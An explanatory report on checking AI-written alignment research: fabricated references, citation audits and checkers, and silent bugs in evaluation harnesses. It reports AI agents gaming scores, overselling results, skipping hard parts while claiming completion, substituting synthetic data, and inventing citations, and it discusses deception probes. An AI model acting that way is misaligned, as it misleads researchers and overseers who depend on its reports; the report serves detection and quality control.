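# Quality control for AI-written code and documentation in alignment research

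## What AI agents write in alignment research, and how it can go wrong

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and how to tell when they do not. Much of it is experimental. Researchers test how a language model behaves, or examine what happens inside it, and publish what they find. Developers use those findings to judge whether a model is safe to release. AI agents now do much of the writing for this research. These agents are language models that can edit files, run programs and work on a task for hours without a person directing each step. They make mistakes, as people do, and quality control means finding those mistakes before anyone relies on the work.

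The three products that matter most here are interpretability code, evaluation harnesses and methods write-ups. A language model turns its input into an output through long lists of numbers called activations, and interpretability research tries to explain the model's behaviour from those internal computations. Interpretability code records activations, fits small models to them, and sometimes alters them to see what changes. An evaluation harness is the program that runs a model on test tasks, grades its answers and computes the score. If a developer announces that a model refused 97% of harmful requests, a harness produced that figure, and few readers will ever look at the underlying answers. A methods write-up is the paper, report or README file that describes what the researchers did, which settings they used and whose earlier work they built on. The code, data, logs and output files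 behind a write-up are its artifacts.

### How much of this agents write

The clearest public figure covers all the code at one company. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of its merged code as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Company leaders had also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure counts only lines that engineers merged to production and that Anthropic could attribute to Claude. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that the fraction depends on whether one counts code such as single-use scripts. For alignment research, the wider count is probably more informative, since an interpretability experiment is often a single-use script.

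OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures agents' work in time rather than lines of code. It reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Research and infrastructure code dominated the agents' output in January. By August, every category of work had grown, including the analysis of experiments and the communication of findings, though high-level planning remained a minimal fraction. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

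Outside the big laboratories, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and found that half regularly use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Respondents also reported a median threefold gain in speed, but this figure is much less reliable. An earlier METR experiment found that people overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. People are better at reporting which program they use than at estimating how long their work would have taken without it. The sample also relies on volunteers, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

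None of these figures isolates alignment research, where the evidence is mostly individual cases. The interpretability company Goodfire reports in *You and Your Research Agent* that all its researchers and engineers use AI tools daily, and it built its own agent to run interpretability experiments. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a researcher describes setting Claude to work on sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features. Claude found a 2010 paper, adapted its algorithm and gained a few percentage points on a synthetic benchmark. The researcher had never heard of the algorithm and had not yet verified that the improvements carry over to real language models. Some agents propose, run and analyse alignment experiments with little human direction. Such an agent is called an automated alignment researcher (AAR), after the ones in Anthropic's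 *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). A later Anthropic project had Claude train models to reduce common alignment failures.

### Who normally checks it

Whether AI-written work gets reviewed depends on where it ends up. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes to the codebase for bugs and security flaws before anyone can merge them. Human review there has become a bottleneck. An experiment that stays in a researcher's notebook may never go through the automated review.

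Public evaluation harnesses get more attention. Inspect Evals is a library of them under the UK AI Security Institute. Its *Technical Contribution Guide* encourages contributors to use coding agents, provided a human reviews and tests all AI-written production code before submission. A language model then does an automated initial review, followed by a review from the human maintainers.

Most alignment research papers appear first on arXiv, a server that hosts papers before peer review. Research Information reported posts by Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, saying that each author takes full responsibility for a paper's contents, "irrespective of how the contents were generated". Authors who break this rule risk a one-year suspension. CERN Courier (2026) reports that a suspension requires "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked output, such as a citation to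 a paper that does not exist or a leftover instruction from the model to fill in the real numbers. A wrong number that looks plausible would not meet that standard.

An agent writing software can run the program's test suite and keep revising until the tests pass. Goodfire points out that research has no equivalent test for whether a finding is true, so an agent has trouble telling whether an experiment is complete or its result correct. People have to check, and the time they have for this is now the main limit on how many agent-run experiments Goodfire can use.

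### A probe for deception

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to test whether a probe can detect when a language model is deceiving its user, and to write up the result. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. Most are linear, meaning they raise a flag when a weighted sum of the activations passes a threshold. Probes take little compute and require no change to the model. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites earlier probes that reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on kinds of deception absent from their training data. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random deceptive example higher than a random honest one; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

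The agent collects transcripts, labels each one honest or deceptive, and records the model's activations on them. It trains the probe on some of them and holds out the rest as a test set, to be used only after the method is fixed. Then it picks a threshold, computes the scores and writes a paper with 40 references. The code runs without crashing, and the draft reads well.

Five kinds of error could be in it.

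A fabricated reference is a citation to a work that does not exist. For example, an agent might justify its choice of layer by citing a made-up study with a plausible title and authors.

A silent metric bug is a fault in scoring or logging code that yields a plausible number and no error message. For example, a labelling script that counts a transcript as deceptive only if the grader's verdict begins with "Yes" will label "Clearly deceptive" as honest, yet the final score is still a believable 0.91. Liu, in *The Engineering Foundations in Empirical AI Safety*, describes a similar fault in a refusal test. A script that looks for the word "cannot" will miss "I will not help you" and may mark a safe model unsafe. Liu worries that a bug in safety research gives no explicit signal, and that one agent may be writing the test meant to catch another.

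An unjustified convention is a method choice, such as a threshold or a sample size, that could change the result but that the author makes without stating a reason. For example, an agent might set a probe's threshold so that it wrongly flags 2% of honest transcripts, because 2% looks customary, and never try another value. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified statements with an AUROC of 0.979 caught 56.8% of the deceptive cases at a false-positive rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%. *AgentDecept* reports both figures. If it had reported only the first, without giving a reason, readers who needed a false-positive rate of 1% might have expected the probe to catch about three times as many deceptive cases as it would.

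A paper-artifact mismatch is a reported number, method or setting that doesn't match the artifacts. For example, a write-up might report 500 held-out transcripts when the logs contain only 312 because the rest timed out.

A gamed score is a high score achieved in a way the metric's designers did not intend. For example, suppose an agent is trying to raise the AUROC of a deception probe, and every deceptive transcript in the dataset happens to open with an instruction to lie. The agent trains the probe on the opening lines, so the probe can score well by detecting the instruction rather than the deception.

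### Code, conclusions and intent

Two questions separate these errors. Does the code do what the write-up describes? And does the result support what the authors conclude from it?

| Error | Does the code do what the write-up describes? | Does the result support the conclusion? |
|---|---|---|
| Paper-artifact mismatch | No | Perhaps, once someone corrects the write-up |
| Silent metric bug | No | Unknown until someone fixes the code and runs it again |
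| Unjustified convention | Yes | Only if other reasonable choices give the same answer |
| Gamed score | Often yes | No |
| Fabricated reference | It can | Not where the argument leans on the missing work |

The fabricated reference belongs with threats to the conclusion because an invented study can easily make an unjustified convention look justified. It fits less well than the others, since a reader can expose it with a library search, without looking at the code or the result.

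Anyone who has a project's artifacts can, in principle, check whether the code matches its description. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) applies this to interpretability projects by running their code as well as reading their reports. But a conclusion can be wrong even when the code matches its description and has no bugs, and debugging would not reveal the error. For example, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) re-examined eight earlier probes and notes that some presented by their developers as deception probes are in effect trained as lie detectors, because they learn to tell false statements from true ones. This is different from detecting deception, since a model playing a character who believes the earth is flat says false things without deceiving anyone, and a model can mislead a user with carefully chosen truths.

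A probe's score also depends on the data the researcher tests it on. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites work in which, after further reinforcement learning, the mean score across four models fell to 0.376 outside the training domain, which is worse than chance. A score of 0.98 on one dataset supports a claim only about that dataset, but the agent will probably claim more in its draft.

Others studying AI-written research make much the same distinction. In *AI for Auto-Research*, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn of code that runs but implements the wrong algorithm, and of fluent manuscripts that conceal unsupported claims. Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* separates checks that an agent can make by reading the code from checks on whether an evaluation measures what its name implies.

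Reviewers can count the errors in an agent's work without knowing its motive, which is often unclear. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes agents that oversell their work, skip the harder parts of a task and claim to have finished, but says that in many cases it is unclear how much this comes from bad aims and how much from a lack of ability. Goodfire saw agents generate synthetic data when a bug blocked the real results, and accept an obviously flawed 100% accuracy as a breakthrough, which could have been cheating or naivety. If a write-up reports 500 transcripts and the logs contain 312, the mismatch is an error whatever caused it. Even the definition of a gamed score refers only to what the metric's designers intended, not to the agent's aims.

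An agent's motive does seem to help predict its next error. A merely careless agent should err in both directions, while one that seeks to look successful should err towards good news. But a reviewer can check for this pattern without knowing the motive, by recording whether each error made the result look better or worse. If 18 errors out of 20 made it look better, there is a systematic cause, though it may not be the agent. Researchers look harder for bugs when a result is disappointing than when it is pleasing, so bugs that improve the result are more likely to go unnoticed.

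### What to divide by

Suppose one of the 40 references in the probe paper is fabricated. Then 2.5% of the references are fabricated, but 100% of the papers contain a fabricated reference, because there is only one paper. With more papers, the gap between the two rates depends on how the errors cluster. If 100 papers have 40 references each, and 20 of the 4,000 references are fabricated, the rate per reference is 0.5%. The rate per paper could be as high as 20%, if the fabrications are in 20 different papers, or as low as 1%, if they are all in one.

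An error rate means little without a stated denominator. A reader deciding whether to trust a citation needs the rate per reference, while a conference deciding how many submissions to send back needs the rate per paper. Errors in code can be counted per line, per scoring function or per experiment, and a single bad line in a harness may spoil every experiment that uses it. Some denominators also leave out inconvenient cases. OpenAI's figure for human intervention, for example, covers only successful tasks.

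Two rates describe how well a checker works. Recall is the share of real errors that it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real errors. (For a probe, deceptive transcripts take the place of errors, so the 56.8% and 18.9% in *AgentDecept* are recalls.) A checker can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose an automated citation checker goes through the 4,000 references above, catches 18 of the 20 fabrications, and wrongly flags 2% of the 3,980 genuine references. Its recall is 90%, but it also raises about 80 false alarms, so only 18 of its 98 flags are real errors and its precision is 18%. Precision falls further as errors become rarer, even if the checker stays the same.

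Precision is easier to measure than recall because a person can check whether each flag marks a real error. Measuring recall requires a list of all the real errors, including those the checker missed, and nobody has such a list in ordinary work. Researchers can instead plant errors and count how many the checker finds, but this only measures recall for planted errors, which may be easier to spot than the ones agents make unprompted.

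## Fabricated references: how common they are and how they are checked

A library search is enough to expose an invented reference, so researchers have checked for them on a very large scale. Two of the audits below each cover about 100 million references. Their rates for the same archive of biomedical papers differ by a factor of more than sixty, probably because they count different things.

### Three ways a reference can be wrong

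Suppose the agent that wrote the probe paper cites a study to justify its choice of layer. The study might not exist, or it might have a different title or different authors. The citation might also be accurate but refer to a study that doesn't cover layers.

A reference is fabricated only if the work it cites does not exist. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, gives an example from interpretability that passed review at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The entry cites "Progress in mechanistic interpretability: Reverse-engineering induction heads in GPT-2" by "Nanda, N." This is probably Neel Nanda, who has written similar articles, but no work with this title exists.

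Citing a real paper with the wrong details is a different problem from fabricating a reference. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, found 16 papers that cite AugMix, a real study of image classifiers, under a wrong title. The error probably came from OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers, whose citation button gave the wrong title to anyone who clicked it. People could have made this mistake without a language model, and a reader could still find the study.

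Some entries fall between fabricated references and real ones with errors. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, describes "chimeric" references, which combine parts of real publications into one that does not exist. One has the correct arXiv number for the well-known Self-Refine paper, but its authors are invented and "with GPT-4" is added to the title. İlter counts this as fabricated, but another auditor might count it as a real paper with incorrect details, which would lower the fabrication rate.

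A citation to a real work that doesn't support the claim is harder to catch than an invented reference, because every lookup will find the work. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, consider this problem more common than invented references, but neither they nor the other audits discussed here measure it.

### Why language models invent references

A language model working from memory writes a reference as it writes any other text, by producing one likely word after another. The likeliest words are usually correct for a famous paper, because its reference appears many times in the training data, but for an obscure paper the model fills in missing details with plausible ones. The result looks right because references follow strict formats, so a familiar surname, some technical vocabulary, a well-known conference and a recent year are enough to make one convincing.

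*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which models were more accurate on papers with more citations. When the models cited real works, they got the title right most often and the DOI (a string of characters that permanently identifies a publication) least often. A model can piece together a title from what it knows about a paper's subject, but that knowledge doesn't help it guess a DOI.

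Xu and colleagues asked 13 models, nearly all from 2025, for references in 40 fields of computer science. The share of invalid references ranged from 14% for DeepSeek's model to 95% for Tencent's. It also rose with the supposed date of publication, from 28% for works dated 2000 to 99% for works dated 2025. This is a problem for alignment research, which relies heavily on recent preprints. But the test may overstate the rate in ordinary use. Xu and colleagues requested 10, 20 or 30 references per prompt, so a model that ran out of real ones had to invent the rest or give fewer than requested.

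Whether the prompt asks for citations seems to matter. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected 69,557 citations from ten models and found that no model cited anything unless the prompt asked for it. An agent that has to write a related-work section receives such a request.

A model could also leave a gap or say that it doesn't know of a suitable source, but some models rarely do. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess on factual questions that they fail to answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. These questions don't test citations, so the rates don't apply directly to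 references. But a model that guesses at facts will probably guess at references too, and the low rates for Google's models suggest that guessing is avoidable.

An agent can avoid most fabrication by searching a database and copying the record it finds. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* reports that tools that do this consistently reduce both invented works and wrong details. Yet Zhao and colleagues date the steepest rise in non-existent references to mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and suggest that AI search tools and research assistants contributed. Both could be true if search tools make each reference more reliable but lead authors to accept many more references they haven't read.

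### What the audits found

GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, ran its citation checker on 4,841 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. Its staff then checked each flagged citation by hand and confirmed 100 fakes in 53 papers, or 1.1% of the papers scanned. Some accounts say 51 papers. According to Ansari, GPTZero's page gives that number in one place, but its table lists 53. Ansari classed 66 of the 100 as complete inventions and 27 as mixtures of true and false details, so the count includes more than wholly fabricated references. One of the mixtures cites a real paper but omits two authors, adds one and names the wrong conference.

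Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined 17,842 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, the main conferences on language processing. They extracted 741,656 references, kept those that mention arXiv or a conference in this family, and searched databases for the titles. They then checked by hand the 2,950 papers with at least one unmatched title, stopping at the first fake in each. They found 20 papers with a fake in 2024 (0.28%) and 275 in 2025 (2.59%). Their broad definition of a fake includes references to real works with at least two key details wrong, but they must have missed some fakes because they skipped references to other kinds of venue.

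Xu and colleagues used their software to check 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security, from 2020 onward. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month reviewing the 2,530 references it flagged and judged 739 invalid, including 603 that they could not trace to any publication. The share of papers with an invalid reference was between 0.76% and 0.98% in every year from 2020 to 2024, then rose to 1.61% in 2025. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so it can't explain the cases before then. Typing errors, copied mistakes and papers that never became public can look just like references that a model made up.

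The team also examined 400 references that the software had accepted and found nothing wrong. This sample is too small to confirm the rate they report, because the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.75%, over twenty times the reported rate.

Zhao and colleagues looked up the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology), SSRN (social science) and PubMed Central (biomedicine). To account for ordinary errors, they measured how far the share of unmatched titles had risen above its level before language models became common. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% on PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN. If the trend held until December, the four archives gained 146,932 non-existent references in 2025.

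This method can't identify which references are fake, and anything else that made titles harder to match after 2022 would inflate the result. But the excess is larger in fields and papers whose prose shows more signs of AI writing, so language models are probably the main cause.

Topaz and colleagues checked references individually in an audit published in *The Lancet* and summarised in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026). The audit covered 2.5 million papers on PubMed Central, from January 2023 to February 2026, and the 97.1 million references in them that carry a DOI or a PubMed number. They counted a reference as fabricated if its identifier led to a different work and no database had its title. One paper in 2,828 contained such a reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

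Over the whole period, this comes to 0.004% of the references checked, while Zhao and colleagues estimate 0.27% for the same archive. Part of the gap is due to timing, since the *Lancet* audit averages over years when the rate was lower. The rest may come from fabricated references without an identifier, which Topaz and colleagues didn't check, and from real works that Zhao and colleagues counted as fabricated because their databases didn't contain them.

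İlter's audit shows how badly an automated count can go wrong. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. In November, İlter withdrew that result and blamed the software, which had read the references from PDF files, where lost spaces corrupt identifiers, and had recovered no references from 16 of the papers. Using the papers' source files instead, İlter found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. None of the 13 was among the 939 citations that the first audit had labelled "phantoms".

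| Audit | Sample | What it counts | Papers with at least one | Share of references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, as told by Ansari | 4,841 NeurIPS papers, 2025 | Invented works and false details | 1.1% | Not reported |
| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842 language-processing papers, 2024–25 | Invented works, and real ones with two or more wrong details | 1.7% (2.6% in 2025) | Not counted |
| Xu and colleagues | 56,381 AI and security papers, 2020–25 | Untraceable works | 0.86% | 0.03% |
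| Zhao and colleagues | 2.5 million papers on four archives | Rise in unmatched titles | Not used here | 0.21% to 1.91%, August 2025 |
| Topaz and colleagues, as told by Badalova and Mayr | 2.5 million biomedical papers, 2023 to early 2026 | Untraceable works with a mismatched identifier | 0.11% (0.36% in early 2026) | 0.004% |
| İlter | 50 surveys on language models, 2025–26 | Untraceable and chimeric works | 8% | 0.14% |

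It seems fair to estimate that between 1% and 4% of papers at the big AI and language conferences in 2025 had at least one fabricated reference. The top of that range comes from EMNLP 2025, where Sakai and colleagues found fabricated references in 3.7% of papers.

All six audits cover papers that people submitted, with or without AI help. None gives a rate for alignment papers, or for posts on the forums where alignment researchers often publish first. The NeurIPS and arXiv figures are probably the closest comparisons for work that a person has at least looked over. Papers that agents write on their own may be much worse. In ResearchArena, 8%, 36% or 72% of papers had fake references, depending on the agent, though these figures also count references with wrong bibliographic details.

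Most affected papers have only one or two fake references, which makes the fakes hard to spot. A reviewer who checks five of a paper's 40 references has a one-in-eight chance of finding the fake if there is only one. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 23 of 30 reviewers said they did not examine references thoroughly, and 39 of 94 researchers admitted to pasting in reference entries without checking them. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication and estimate that 85% of the non-existent references remained in the published versions.

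### Checking a reference step by step

Checking a reference starts with extracting it intact from the document. PDF files are a poor source, as İlter discovered. Sakai and colleagues found that a popular extraction tool sometimes returned only about ten references from a paper with fifty. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) measured extraction accuracy field by field. A rule-based parser got the authors right in 86% of entries, and a language model that reread the same text raised this to 98%. Extraction is unnecessary for anyone who has the paper's BibTeX file, which stores each reference as labelled fields, and a team checking its own agent's paper will always have that file.

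The checker then looks up the reference, following its DOI or arXiv number if it has one and otherwise searching for the title in databases such as Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. A missing record in one database is weak evidence that a reference is fake, because every database has gaps and some queries fail. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) gave models lookup tools and found that the models tended to call a reference fake as soon as one database returned nothing. With a lookup tool, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 43% of real references, more than three times its rate without one. A better rule is to flag a reference only if it is missing from all the databases, and to send other doubtful cases to a person.

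A match can also mislead, because Google Scholar lists some works that it has found only in other papers' reference lists. Zhao and colleagues found a growning number of these entries for works that do not exist. The match therefore has to lead to the work itself, such as a publisher's page or a PDF, not just to other papers that cite it.

The checker then compares the title, authors, venue, year and identifier with the record. This step catches the fake version of Self-Refine, even though its arXiv number works. The comparison is hard to automate. A program that compared author names flagged only two of İlter's nine chimeric references, and İlter had to read the entries to find the others. Genuine references sometimes fail to match too, because authors rename their preprints, publish them at a conference the following year, or use different forms of their names, such as Kate and Katherine.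 Li and colleagues use a third verdict, "potential", for entries that need a person to decide.

Finally, someone has to open the source and check whether it supports the sentence that cites it. Suppose the probe paper says linear probes detect deception in deployed models, and cites an experiment in which researchers told a model to lie. The authors, title and DOI are correct, but the claim goes well beyond the experiment. Zhao and colleagues say reliable automated methods for detecting this kind of error are still under development.

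Reading the sources for 40 references takes most of a working day at ten minutes each. An agent could shorten this work by storing the passage it relies on next to each citation. A simple text search would then show whether the passage appears in the source, and the reader could check the claim against a paragraph instead of a whole paper.

### How well automated checkers do

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses several language-model agents to check references automatically, but it does not read the cited works. One agent extracts the entry from the PDF, and another compares it with a store of already verified references. If there is no close match, a third runs a Google search and reads the top results, and a fourth compares the title, authors, venue and identifier with what the search found. The system consults Google Scholar and publishers' records only if these steps don't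 settle the case. It labels a reference fake if it finds no record or if a key field doesn't match, so real works cited with wrong details can also be labelled fake. It allows for small differences, such as a preprint's later publication.

Shi and colleagues tested CiteAudit, GPTZero and several general models on two sets of references. The real-world set has 2,889 correct references and 467 faulty ones from actual manuscripts. The generated set has 3,586 correct references and 2,500 that they made by altering real ones.

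| Checker | Faulty references caught, real-world set | Correct references wrongly flagged, real-world set | Correct references wrongly flagged, generated set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 95% | 5% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 26% | 94% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 48% | 0% |
| GPTZero | 72% | 47% | 17% |

CiteAudit performs much better than the other checkers on the real-world set, but the other checkers' results are strange. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the correct references in the generated set but almost half of those in the real-world set. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern. Shi and colleagues describe the two sets as consistent, which is hard to reconcile with such large differences.

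The GPTZero result also conflicts with the tool's results at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. According to *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), GPTZero flagged 9,000 of the 700,000 citations in ICLR's 2026 submissions, or 1.3%. If it wrongly flagged 47% of correct references, it would have flagged more than 300,000. Perhaps Shi and colleagues used different settings, or counted minor warnings as accusations of fabrication. Either way, their comparison is better evidence about CiteAudit than about the other tools, and someone who didn't build CiteAudit still needs to test it.

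Kim and colleagues compared more checkers, using a benchmark of 2,526 references that covers 14 types of error. Without lookup tools, twelve general models wrongly flagged between 5% and 70% of the real references. Claude Opus 4.7 was among the best when tested in September 2026, catching 91% of the fakes and wrongly flagging 15% of the real references, but in May it had wrongly flagged only 7%. Rewording the prompt changed some models' false-alarm rates by 10 to 37 percentage points. A team using one of these models as a checker should therefore measure its error rate with the team's own prompt, and repeat the measurement from time to time.

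Some models also flag real references as fabricated because they don't recognize them. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of the real references in the main set, most of which date from 2021 to 2023, and 76% of those from 2024 and 2025. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, which have more recent training data, showed almost no increase. An alignment paper may cite work that is only weeks old, which is too recent to be in any model's training data.

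The best design in this comparison uses a conventional program to search databases and passes only the uncertain cases to a language model. It caught 99% of the fakes and wrongly flagged under 4% of the real references. Kim and colleagues developed the program alongside the test, so they treat these results as an upper limit on performance.

Li and colleagues got better results from general models, perhaps because each of their altered references has one clear mistake. When given BibTeX files, GPT-5.5 caught 97% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 6% of the real references. Their own checker, CiteTracer, caught nearly all the fakes and wrongly flagged 3% of the real references. It also detected 97% of 957 fabricated citations from papers that conferences had rejected. Somebody had already caught all of these, so the result is weak evidence of how well CiteTracer detects fakes that escape notice.

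Free tools do worse. Badalova and Mayr tried five of them on 104 references, 33 of which were faulty. Each tool caught between 18 and 32 of the faulty references, but also flagged between 20 and 53 of the 71 good ones.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose a checker has 95% recall and wrongly flags 2% of real references, which would be excellent by the standards above. If it checks 10,000 references, of which 1% are fabricated, it catches 95 fakes and raises 198 false alarms, so its precision is 32%.

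The odds that a flag is correct are the odds that any reference is fabricated, multiplied by the ratio of recall to the false-alarm rate:

odds that a flag is correct = (fabricated ÷ real) × (recall ÷ false-alarm rate)

The odds that a flagged reference is fabricated are (1 ÷ 99) × (0.95 ÷ 0.02), or about 0.48, which is roughly one correct flag for every two false alarms. Raising recall from 95% to 100% would barely improve these odds, but halving the false-alarm rate would double them.

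Fabrication is probably rarer than 1% in most fields. At İlter's rate of 0.14%, the same checker would catch 13 fakes and raise 200 false alarms, so only 6% of the references it flagged would be fake (its precision). CiteAudit had a precision of 75% on its real-world set, where 14% of the references were faulty. If only 1% had been faulty, the same recall and false-alarm rate would have given a precision of 16%.

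In all three audits, most of the flagged references turned out to be false alarms. İlter checked 326 suspicious references by hand and found 13 fabrications. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of papers on computing education, narrowed 464 candidates to 30. Xu and colleagues' flags were more often correct, with 739 invalid references among 2,530 flagged.

This matters more to a conference than to an individual author. Ten thousand references are about as many as 250 papers contain, so the checker in the example raises roughly one flag per paper, which an author can settle in a few minutes. A conference with 700,000 citations to check would face about 14,000 false alarms.

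A conference can manage the checking by starting with papers that have several unmatched titles. Sakai and colleagues found a fake reference in only 5% of papers with one unmatched title, but in 77% of those with four or more. But two-thirds of the papers with fakes had only one or two unmatched titles, so a conference that checked only the worst cases would miss most of them.

### Rules and penalties

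arXiv can suspend an author for a year for citing a paper that does not exist, if the evidence is "incontrovertible". In October 2026 it also began to limit how many papers each person may submit, and Gault (2026) reports that submissions had doubled in two years and that moderators were struggling to keep up. arXiv's announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), sets the limit at two papers a month. Jones (2026), in *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?*, describes a debate that the cap has sharpened, over how to protect the scientific literature from low-quality AI output. The cap doesn't check any references, but it does reduce the number of unchecked papers that one person can post. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, whose job does not include auditing reference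 lists.

ICLR ran an automated checker on its 2026 submissions, and its chairs rejected without review any paper in which they confirmed a fabricated reference. Li and colleagues collected 807 such references from 647 rejected submissions. If these all came from GPTZero's 9,000 flags, only about one flag in eleven was confirmed, and ICLR reported a significant false-positive rate. The machine-learning conference ICML and the security conference ACM CCS have announced similar policies. According to Badalova and Mayr, ACL found citations to non-existent works in more than 100 papers it had already accepted for 2026 and issued a statement on rejecting papers for this reason.

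Sakai and colleagues argue against immediate penalties because a bad reference may come from Google Scholar, a reference manager or another paper, and so does not prove that the author used AI. They would rather give authors tools to check references before submission. The AugMix case supports them, since an author could have read that study carefully and still copied the wrong title from OpenReview. But it supports them only when a reference has wrong details, because it is hard to see how an author could have read a paper that does not exist.

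Penalizing fabricated references also requires defining them, and Kim and colleagues point out that conferences haven't agreed on a definition. One open question is whether a real paper cited with the wrong venue counts as fabricated, and the answer changes which checker ranks first in their tests. They also warn that every flag accuses a named author, and that at realistic rates most of these accusations are false. The burden would also fall unevenly. Zhao and colleagues found that arXiv papers with non-existent references had senior authors who had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than their peers.

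The argument for penalties is that authors can check their own references much more easily than anyone else can. An author can look up 40 references in an hour or two, whereas Xu and colleagues needed sixteen people and a month to sort through their flags. In their survey, 91.5% of researchers said that authors are mainly responsible for accurate citations, and 70% strongly supported automated checks at submission.

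Most of the objections concern false accusations and honest mistakes. A conference could address them by asking the author to produce the source before imposing any penalty. The author can do this only if the source exists, even if it is an obscure thesis or was cited under a wrong title. But these rules don't cover citations that fail to support the claim, and an agent could comply by citing real papers that nobody on the project has read.

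## Silent bugs in the code that scores models

Unlike references, scores can't be checked against a database. If a harness reports that a model deceived its user in 28% of transcripts, that number looks equally believable whether the code works or has a bug.

### How a silent bug differs from other faults

A silent metric bug produces a wrong score without the error message that a crash would give, so the researcher may not know that anything needs fixing. The script in the earlier example, which looks only for the word "cannot", still returns a plausible figure for how often a model refuses harmful requests.

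The same test would be badly designed if every request in it were so blatant that any model would refuse. The code would do what its author intended, but the score would be poor evidence of how the model handles subtler requests. A developer could also game the score by training the model to open every answer with "I cannot" and then give the harmful instructions anyway.

A researcher can usually fix a silent bug by correcting the code and rescoring the stored answers. Fixing a badly designed test is much more work because it requires new questions or a new grading rule.

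Design faults seem to be very common in safety tests. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The model flagged a major issue in 25.7% of all tasks and in 42.2% of the 3,900 safety and alignment tasks, the highest share of the nine fields. Human reviewers then checked 56 of the major issues and confirmed 73% fully and 91% at least in part. Those 56 came from 12 prominent benchmarks, so the model may be less accurate on safety tasks in general.

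Some faults could be called either bugs or bad design. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asks for a list of drugs as SMILES strings, which encode a molecule's structure as text. The grading script searches the list for drug names such as "Foscarnet", so an agent that follows the instructions fails. Several rounds of human review missed this, probably because the instructions and the script each look fine when read alone.

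### From the prompt to the log

A harness builds a prompt, collects the model's answer, extracts the relevant part, grades it, combines the grades and stores the result. Each step can go wrong without stopping the program.

Bugs can corrupt the prompt before the model responds. Chat models expect a template that separates the developer's instructions from the user's message, and many do much worse without it. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) also warns of hidden truncation, in which the server drops the end of a prompt that is too long for the model, gives no warning, and the model is marked wrong on a question it never received.

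The software that runs the model can also contain silent bugs. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang et al., 2026) collected 90 silent errors from vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running language models quickly. One affected Google's Gemma 3. Some of the model's layers should look back over only a limited stretch of text, but vLLM applied that limit to every layer. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, fell by nearly 30%, and developers spent months misdiagnosing the problem. The model's answers remained fluent. In one, it added up a food order line by line and got $100 instead of $29.

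An error like this would also affect interpretability work. The activations would come from a computation that the correctly implemented model never performs, so a probe trained on them might not work on that model.

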